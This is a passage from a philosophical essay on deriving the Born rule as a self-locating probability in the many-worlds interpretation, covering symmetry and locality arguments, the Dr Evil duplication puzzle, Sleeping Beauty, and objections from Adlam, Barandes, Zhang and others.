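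Local supervenience fails if collapse is a real process, because a measurement at B then instantly changes the state at A, so the first proof used the ban on signalling. Waegell and McQueen (2020), in *Reformulating Bell's Theorem*, later added that the ban would also be enough for the many-worlds proof. They think local supervenience may well be true if a region's quantum state is its reduced density matrix. But they deny that a theory with a single universal wave function is local in the stricter sense of having no causal influences faster than light.

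The many-worlds proof uses these premises:

1. Each sleeper has split, so there is an answer to which room he is in.
2. His probabilities for the possible answers sum to one.
3. Sleepers whose situations differ only by a rotation of the whole arrangement should assign corresponding probabilities.
4. Whatever happens in a region depends only on the quantum description of that region and its immediate vicinity.
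5. Whether a sleeper's probability is correct is a matter of what happens in his region.
6. Every legitimate way of measuring a quantity gives the same probabilities.

These premises are not enough to give Alex a probability of 1/3.

### Does symmetry give a third?

The rotation that takes A to B also takes Alex to Bob. Symmetry therefore requires Alex to treat his own found room as Bob treats his. It doesn't require Alex to treat his own found room as he treats Bob's. This assignment is as symmetric as one that gives 1/3 throughout:

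| | Alex in his found room | Bob in his found room | Charlie in his found room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex assigns | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob assigns | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Charlie assigns | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to one, and rotating the arrangement leaves the table unchanged. Alex might find his 1/2 natural, since he has one descendant in each of his two rooms. To exclude the table, the proof needs the further premise that all three men assign the same probability to the same world. The numbers in each column are then equal, and every entry must be 1/3.

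This premise holds automatically in a collapse theory, because the physical chance that the detector at A will click is the same for everyone. Self-location probabilities belong to particular people, so an argument is needed to show that they agree. Chua and Chen (2023), in *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse*, restate the proof by saying that each agent should give every outcome the same credence because the outcomes are symmetric. But they are not symmetric for Alex, since only one of them moves him to another room.

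There is a good argument for agreement if the men can compare notebooks. Suppose they go through the experiment 900 times. In every world their finds add up to 900, an average of 300 each, but by the table each man should expect 450, so they cannot all be right about the world they share. However, this argument works only if the probabilities should match the records of a shared world, and someone who thinks of them as purely personal might not accept that.

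The example of the three men also raises a problem for the paper's way of counting observers. Until something from B or C reaches Alex, his state is the same whether Bob or Charlie found the particle. By the standard McQueen and Vaidman apply to the closed notebook, there is one Alex in the ready room who belongs to both worlds, so he cannot be uncertain which is his.

Both problems disappear if helpers carry a single sleeper to one of three identical rooms on the circle. The rotation then takes each of her descendants to the next, so symmetry alone makes their probabilities equal. Vaidman's derivation in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* works in much this way. For the electron with amplitudes 1/√3 and √(2/3), helpers would make another measurement near the sleeper in room B and carry her to one of two new rooms according to the result. There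 are now three descendants, each with amplitude 1/√3, and once their surroundings are identical and symmetrically arranged, each has a probability of 1/3. By locality, what the helpers did at B cannot have changed the probability of room A, so it must have been 1/3 from the start, and the probability of room B must have been 2/3.

### A split observer and a mixed matrix

In *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Ground the Born Rule?*, Gao (2025) argues that the proof combines two incompatible descriptions of the observer. Self-location uncertainty needs an observer who has split, and each descendant then has a definite local state. A mixed density matrix, one containing more than one state, would describe an observer who has not split. Gao adds that using the mixed matrix after a split gives false predictions. An observer who has seen "up" is certain to see "up" again if she repeats the measurement,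 but for equal amplitudes the mixed matrix still gives "down" a weight of 1/2.

The matrix describes region A, not one of Alex's descendants. One of its terms contains Alex in the found room and the other contains him in the ready room, so it describes an Alex who has split. It is mixed because region A is entangled with the regions outside it, and Alex's splitting doesn't remove that entanglement. An observer who has seen "up" knows which term is hers and should use only that one, but Alex can't do this because he doesn't know which term is his.

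Gao anticipates a reply based on the spatial set-up, and answers that its observers are distinct from the start, so none of them has to split. Alex, Bob and Charlie are three people from the start, but each of them also splits between his own two rooms.

The proof gets the 1/3 from the symmetric case and uses the matrix only to show that nothing at A changes when the packets go to Daniel. The charge would be more serious if the proof took the probability from the matrix, since treating the weights as probabilities would assume the Born rule.

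### Does the circle matter?

Jer Steeger and James Read (2025) think that the circle plays no special part in the proof. In *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, they reconstruct the three-packet case using unitary transformations, the reversible changes that quantum mechanics allows. For any branches of equal amplitude, some of these transformations exchange two branches and leave the total state unchanged, whether or not the branches contain things in different places. Rotating the circle is a special case.

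They rely on the principle that chance is an intrinsic property of an isolated macroscopic state. If a transformation takes a state S with outcome X to a state S′ with outcome X′, then

ch(X | S) = ch(X′ | S′)

When a transformation exchanges two outcomes but leaves S unchanged, the outcomes must have equal chances. This argument applies directly to spin. Steeger and Read object to the swap between spin and position because it makes a spin's symmetries depend on spatial properties from which the spin may be isolated. They also ask McQueen and Vaidman for an explicit model of how decoherence spreads through space and a precise account of that model's symmetries.

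The request for a model is reasonable, but the circle is more useful than Steeger and Read allow. In *Derivations of the Born Rule*, Vaidman had already questioned proofs that exchange abstract states. Real outcomes usually differ in more than amplitude, and he doubts that exchanging them shows that the other differences are irrelevant. Places on a circle are alike to begin with, and the ban on signalling then implies that later changes to a distant packet don't matter. Steeger and Read gain generality by assuming that no such exchange affects chance. Their principle also gives each outcome a single chance for all observers, so it includes the agreement that Alex, Bob and Charlie lacked.

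### Testing a rule from inside one world

Local supervenience is a principle about physical events, and it isn't obvious that it applies to the correctness of someone's credence. McQueen and Vaidman acknowledge that their proof assumes probabilities in the many-worlds interpretation are physically testable. On that assumption, Alex could test his probabilities against his records of many runs.

However, some of his descendants will have records that fit the rule badly. After 900 runs, his detector will have clicked at least 450 times in some worlds, although the total squared amplitude of those worlds is below 10⁻²⁴. Philosophers call them maverick worlds. Albert asks why a believer in many worlds should be surprised by such a record, or count it against the theory, when somebody was bound to have it. Meir Hemmo and Itamar Pitowsky, in *Quantum Probability and Many Worlds* (2007), ask why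 our frequencies should be a better guide to the true theory than those in a maverick world. Physicists in such a world might even have invented their own theory and used its symmetries to prove the rule that fits their records.

McQueen and Vaidman reply that these objections confuse confirming a rule with deducing it. Deducing a rule from the theory requires considering all the worlds, whereas observers confirming it have only their own records to use, and ours agree with the Born rule. They add that collapse theories face the same problem, since maverick records are possible there too. If physicists repeated a run of a thousand experiments 10¹⁰⁰ times, they should expect some of the runs to give misleading results. Believers in collapse neglect such cases because these are so improbable.

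The parallel is close, but a believer in collapse can say that a maverick record will probably never occur, while a believer in many worlds has to say that it does occur and is probably someone else's. The second claim makes sense only if there is already some rule for self-location, so experiments test the many-worlds interpretation together with such a rule. This is still a real test, because a rule that gives Alex a probability of 1/2, tested in the same way as the Born rule, fails when he finds about 300 particles in 900 runs.

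The answer to Hemmo and Pitowsky is that laboratory records are not the only evidence for the Born rule. Air molecules scatter blue light with a much higher amplitude than red, and one needs the Born rule to calculate from those amplitudes how many blue photons eyes absorb. Physicists whose spin experiments had given very misleading results could therefore still discover the rule by explaining why the sky is blue. Vaidman gives the example of a fluorescent bulb, which emits red, green and blue photons but always looks white, because the Born rule fixes the proportions that different cells in the eye absorb.

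This helps observers whose unlucky results are confined to the laboratory. McQueen and Vaidman say that life might be impossible in worlds with a red sky, and that if it did exist, any physicists there would be very unlikely to find a reasonable theory of nature. They don't argue for the second claim, even though it is the one Hemmo and Pitowsky question.

### What unitary physics leaves open

A rule can be testable without being local. Vaidman illustrates this with the "Equal rule", which gives every world the same probability. Alice and Bob share a particle that has equal amplitudes for being at her site and at his, so Alice has a 1/2 probability of being in the world where she finds it. If, just before Alice measures, Bob splits his part of the wave into 100 parts and measures which one contains the particle, there are 101 worlds and her probability drops to 1/101. With enough particles,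 Bob could use this to send Alice a message faster than light, and they could confirm that it had worked when they met.

Yet the Equal rule doesn't conflict with unitary evolution, the deterministic change of the whole quantum state. Only people inside the worlds could send a signal by this method, not a being who could observe all the worlds in superposition.

The example undermines McQueen and Vaidman's claim that the locality of the physics explains why Alex should trust his probability. The physics is just as local under the Equal rule, yet Alex's probability would still change if somebody redirected the packets to Daniel. One has to assume separately that self-location probabilities are local.

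In *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, Vaidman says that nobody can prove the Born rule from unitary quantum mechanics alone, but that derivations from natural assumptions show it is plausible. He suggests that the simplest course may be to postulate that we should expect to find ourselves in a world with Born-rule statistics. He calls this an unusual law because it concerns the subjective experiences of sentient creatures. He thinks every interpretation has to postulate the Born rule, but that in the many-worlds interpretation it is hard even to say what is being postulated, because the rule doesn't correspond to any objective statement about the state of the universe.

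## Duplicates, Sleeping Beauty and whether to count or weigh worlds

Experiments rule out the Equal rule, but philosophers have a serious argument for a very similar rule, based on puzzles about duplicated people that don't involve quantum mechanics.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines a villain in an impregnable base on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. Dr Evil receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has built a replica of his base in its laboratory and put a duplicate of him, "Dup", inside. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's exactly, so he is reading the same message, and he too remembers growing up as Dr Evil. If Dup doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr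 Evil, and that he should surrender.

A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about who, where or when one is. Elga's general principle, Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centred world is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres could not tell their situations apart from their experiences alone. Without the first condition, you would have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat as that you are an ordinary person with the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd.

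Elga's argument concerns a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about the credence in heads of a man who wakes up afterwards:

1. It should be 10 per cent.
2. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

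By the second claim, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". By the third, "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable. Together with the first claim, this implies that the two heads possibilities are also equally probable.

Elga supports the third claim by changing the experiment. The researchers now let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Somebody wakes in either case, so Elga thinks that waking gives no information about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular, because one can justify Elga's assertion only by assuming Indifference from the start. A short calculation makes the charge plausible. Elga also considers a version in which both men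 are awake for five minutes before one of them goes into a coma. Let q be a man's credence during those minutes that he is Al. If he then finds that he is still awake, his credence in heads should be

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q))

This equals 10 per cent only if q is 1/2. If q is 2/3, it is about 18 per cent.

Weatherson (2005) adds in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Someone who does not know the odds is in a different position from someone who knows they are even.

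### A half or a third

The sleepers in rooms A and B meet Elga's conditions because they belong to the same universe and neither can tell which of them she is. Indifference therefore gives each room a probability of 1/2, although the amplitudes are 1/√3 and √(2/3), and physicists find "up" in only about a third of the runs. According to Vaidman, the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that equal probabilities were the natural rule for many worlds, and dismissed the interpretation because this rule contradicts the data.

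McQueen and Vaidman accept counting when the worlds have equal amplitudes, since symmetry then justifies it. When the amplitudes differ, they see no reason to treat all descendants alike. Their analogy is a person who is blindfolded, dropped at a random point in America and asked which state she is in. Alaska covers about a sixth of the country and Rhode Island less than a thousandth, so she would be foolish to assign each of the fifty states a probability of 2 per cent.

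They also show how weighing can agree with counting. If an experimenter splits Daniel's world, in which the particle is at D, into two worlds, each with the same amplitude as the A world, then counting the three worlds equally gives D a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, as the Born rule does.

Someone who counts worlds can reply that D had a probability of 1/2 until the experimenter split it. If she had split the A world instead, counting would have given 2/3 to A. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that splitting a world doesn't change the total probability of its parts. Vaidman considers this assumption very natural and traces it to Everett. Anyone who rejects it has to accept the faster-than-light signals that the Equal rule allows. Counting also requires a definite number of worlds, but decoherence doesn't provide one, because the number depends on how finely one divides the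 state. Weighing worlds by their measures of existence avoids this difficulty.

In *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, Vaidman argues against applying Indifference to worlds of unequal amplitude, even in the strongest case for it that he can construct. In that case, helpers make the sleepers' surroundings identical, so neither sleeper could find out where she is even by investigating, whereas Dr Evil could find out by going outside. But no local operation can remove the difference in the size of the amplitudes. Vaidman writes that "if the amplitudes are different, then the agents are different", so nobody can say that there is no reason to prefer one location to the other.

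The best reply is that a difference between two people isn't by itself a reason to think you are more likely to be one than the other. Dr Evil and Dup differ in where they are and how they came to exist, but Elga still divides the credence equally between them. His definition of similarity doesn't mention amplitude, which neither sleeper can feel. Vaidman's observation shows that the sleepers' situation isn't symmetric, but he also needs locality to show that amplitude is the difference that matters.

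The example of Dr Evil doesn't favour counting, however. In *All is Psi*, Vaidman points out that in classical cases a world either exists or doesn't, so every copy has a measure of 1. Dr Evil and Dup therefore have equal measures, and weighing gives each a probability of 1/2, just as counting does.

Simon Saunders, a philosopher of physics, has proposed a kind of counting that agrees with experiment. He divides the quantum state into parts of equal amplitude and counts those instead of worlds. For the electron, there are two "down" parts for every "up" part, and the ratio stays the same if one divides more finely and gets 600 and 300. Vaidman thinks this describes the Born rule well but doesn't derive it, because no fact determines which part a system belongs to, so nobody can be uncertain about it. He also considers a spin that is almost certain to be up. The detector works in much the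 same way for both results, yet there must be far more parts for "up" than for "down". The two kinds of part must therefore have very different shapes, which makes it less natural to count them equally.

### Sleeping Beauty

Counting also causes trouble when one person wakes at different times. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday; if tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they ask for her credence that the coin landed heads.

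Elga answers 1/3. If the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday evening. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally likely, and the coin landed heads in only one of them. The philosopher David Lewis answers 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake however the coin landed and has learned nothing since.

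In *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, Vaidman presents an argument against 1/2 from joint work with Saunders. Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment in two successive weeks and doesn't know on waking which week it is. If she gives each of the four sequences of tosses a credence of 1/4, as David Lewis's approach requires, her credence that this week's coin landed heads is

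1/4 × 1 (two heads) + 1/2 × 1/3 (one of each) + 1/4 × 0 (two tails) = 5/12

The 1/3 arises because one head and one tail produce three awakenings, only one of them in the heads week. Vaidman thinks that not knowing the week should make no difference, since the coins are all fair. If Beauty instead weights each sequence by its number of awakenings, she gets 1/3 whether the experiment lasts one week or two. Defenders of 1/2 have to say that not knowing the week matters, which is awkward because their answer gets very close to 1/3 if the experiment lasts a hundred years.

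### Three awakenings of equal measure

Now suppose that the experimenters use a quantum coin with equal amplitudes for heads and tails. The states on the two days are

Monday: (1/√2) |heads, Beauty awake⟩ + (1/√2) |tails, Beauty awake⟩

Tuesday: (1/√2) |heads, Beauty asleep⟩ + (1/√2) |tails, Beauty awake⟩

By the standard of the closed notebook, Beauty has not split on Monday if she wakes in the same bed in both worlds, so helpers should move her to a different but identical room after one of the results. Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013), in *The measure of existence of a quantum world*, use the measures of the worlds to find her credence. There are three awakenings, each in a world of measure 1/2. These measures add up to 3/2, so one divides by the total:

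P(heads) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3

Sean Carroll's blog post *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) gives a general formula of this kind, in which the weights need not add up to one because a branch can contain several observers, perhaps at different times. If the electron replaced the coin, with amplitudes 1/√3 for heads and √(2/3) for tails, the weights would be 1/3 for the heads awakening and 2/3 for each of the two tails awakenings, and Beauty's credence in heads would be 1/5.

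Peter Lewis argued in 2007 that a believer in many worlds should answer 1/2. His argument compares the usual experiment with one in which, after tails, the experimenters toss a second quantum coin to decide whether to wake Beauty on Monday or on Tuesday. Both awakenings still occur, but in different worlds. The heads awakening has measure 1/2 and each tails awakening has measure 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Lewis thought Beauty's situation was the same in both experiments. He preferred 1/3 for the ordinary problem, so he saw the mismatch as a difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation.

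Groisman and colleagues reply that the second toss changes the problem. It halves the measure of each tails awakening, whereas waking Beauty twice in the same world doesn't reduce the measure of either awakening. Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *Reply to Lewis*, also defend combining many worlds with the answer 1/3, and say that Lewis underestimates how much metaphysics matters to rational credence. Whether two awakenings occur in the same world or in separate branches seems a good example of a metaphysical fact that could matter.

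Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 for both the classical and the quantum problem. Zhang accuses Groisman and colleagues of normalising twice. On Zhang's view, the squared amplitudes already add up to one, and they are probabilities of worlds, not of awakenings. The original experiment has only one quantum toss, so the heads world has a probability of 1/2, which needs no further normalising.

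Zhang is right that the division is a further step. Read literally, McQueen and Vaidman's postulate gives a probability of 1/2 for being in the heads world, and one has to extend it from worlds to awakenings to get 1/3. But Zhang's view conflicts with the postulate once Beauty learns that it is Monday. There is then one awakened Beauty in each world, as in the sleeping-pill experiment, so the postulate gives 1/2, while Zhang gives 2/3. "Double halfers", who answer 1/2 at both stages, agree with the postulate each time, but they have to abandon the usual rule for updating credences on new information.

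| | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Groisman and colleagues | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Zhang | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Vaidman now says that splitting resembles Dr Evil's situation more than Sleeping Beauty's. The descendants of a measurement exist at the same time, as Dr Evil and Dup do, while Beauty's two tails awakenings happen to one person on successive days. If he is right, the answer to Sleeping Beauty can't show whether the many-worlds interpretation is tenable, because the three views differ only in how they treat several awakenings in one world, and the sleeping-pill experiment has just one awakening in each world.

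The comparison also weakens Vaidman's 2001 use of the quantum coin to settle the classical problem. He observed that in the many-worlds interpretation "the coin landed heads" is a claim about which world Beauty is in, so she can change her credence in it without learning anything new about the universe. With an ordinary coin it is a claim about what happened, and David Lewis's objection still needs an answer.

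### Is any credence the right one?

Counters and weighers disagree about which credence is correct, but Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, doubts that any is. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only "superficially" self-locating uncertainty, because her body determined when she woke, and an outsider who knew about human sleep could estimate the time as well as she could. Dr Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating, because an outsider who knew all the facts about him and his duplicate would have nothing left to be uncertain about, and no physical process placed him in one body instead of the other. The ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and Adlam thinks her view favours the double halfers. With a quantum coin and many worlds, all three awakenings belong to the same universe, so the uncertainty is entirely pure.

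Adlam argues that rationality doesn't constrain pure self-locating credences, except perhaps by requiring them to obey the laws of probability. She imagines researchers who make five copies of a sleeping woman and give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They keep the copies in comas for a year and feed each in proportion to her number. On waking, each copy bets on which number is hers. If the copies care equally about one another, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will win. If they care about one another in proportion to body mass, they should all bet on 10. The credences behind these bets only reflect what the copies care about, so no experiment can show that either set is wrong.

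This would undermine McQueen and Vaidman's answer to the man with the fatness measure, because they assume that his descendants have a reason to set their credences by squared amplitude. If Adlam is right, the descendants could weight one another by fatness too.

Adlam's paper discusses an objection suggested by McQueen. If you know that none of the people you might be is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If you learn instead that exactly one of the thousand people you might be is a simulation, surely you should still be nearly certain that you aren't. Adlam replies that your original certainty may have been about a different claim, that experiences like yours are incompatible with being a simulation, and that this claim is false in the second case. But her view still allows you to be 99 per cent sure that you are the one simulation in the thousand, which is hard to accept.

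Adlam explicitly applies her argument to McQueen and Vaidman's symmetry principle, and Adlam and Barandes develop it using a dartboard. A round board looks the same however one rotates it, but this doesn't make every direction equally likely, because the thrower may favour the upper left. The probabilities depend on whether the throwing is symmetric. The many-worlds interpretation has something like the board but nothing like the throw, so Adlam and Barandes conclude that its symmetries give no reason for any credence.

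The comparison with American states is vulnerable to this objection. Alaska deserves more credence than Rhode Island because somebody dropped the blindfolded woman at random, but no random process places an observer in a world. The proof from the three wave packets is less vulnerable. It shows that if there is a correct probability for each of three identical rooms on a circle, it must be 1/3, even if nobody was placed in a room at random. But it doesn't show that there is a correct probability, and Adlam denies that there is one. Her demand for a selecting process would rule out every purely self-locating credence, so anyone who thinks Dr Evil would be wrong to be 99 per cent sure he isn't Dup has a reason to reject that demand.

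### A law about experience

McQueen and Vaidman could simply postulate the right credences. But Adlam and Barandes's objection to Baxter's law applies here too, since a Born postulate cannot be fundamental if the worlds and observers it refers to are not. Adlam and Barandes add that physicists hoped to remove observers from the basic laws by solving the measurement problem, and the postulate would bring them back. They also do not think it helps to call the postulate a rule of rationality, because a sceptic who declined to follow it would be making no identifiable mistake, and two scientists could adopt conflicting rules with no way to test either.

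Vaidman accepts much of this description. He agrees that the law governing the quantum state doesn't fully describe nature without his unusual law about experience. He also grants that a being outside the worlds, able to manipulate and measure them in superposition, could not confirm an observer's self-location probabilities. Albert finds it outrageous that a theory could be confirmed only "for me". Vaidman thinks that anyone who accepts the many-worlds picture must accept this change, and that it is preferable to the randomness and action at a distance of the alternatives.

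Vaidman has a partial answer to the question of what the probability postulate attaches to. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism*, he says the theory already needs a postulate connecting the quantum state of a world with the experience of the people in it, and that this postulate is about us, not about what exists. The probability postulate can attach to the same experiences. Adlam and Barandes would still say that the properties of derived things must follow from the basic laws, and Vaidman must deny that this is true of experience.

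The charge that nobody could test conflicting rules is weaker. The Equal rule and the Born rule conflict, and Vaidman rejects the Equal rule because of laboratory records. That reasoning requires that observers may treat their records as evidence about which worlds they are likely to be in. Adlam and Barandes reject this use of records because every sequence of results occurs in some world, whichever rule one adopts.
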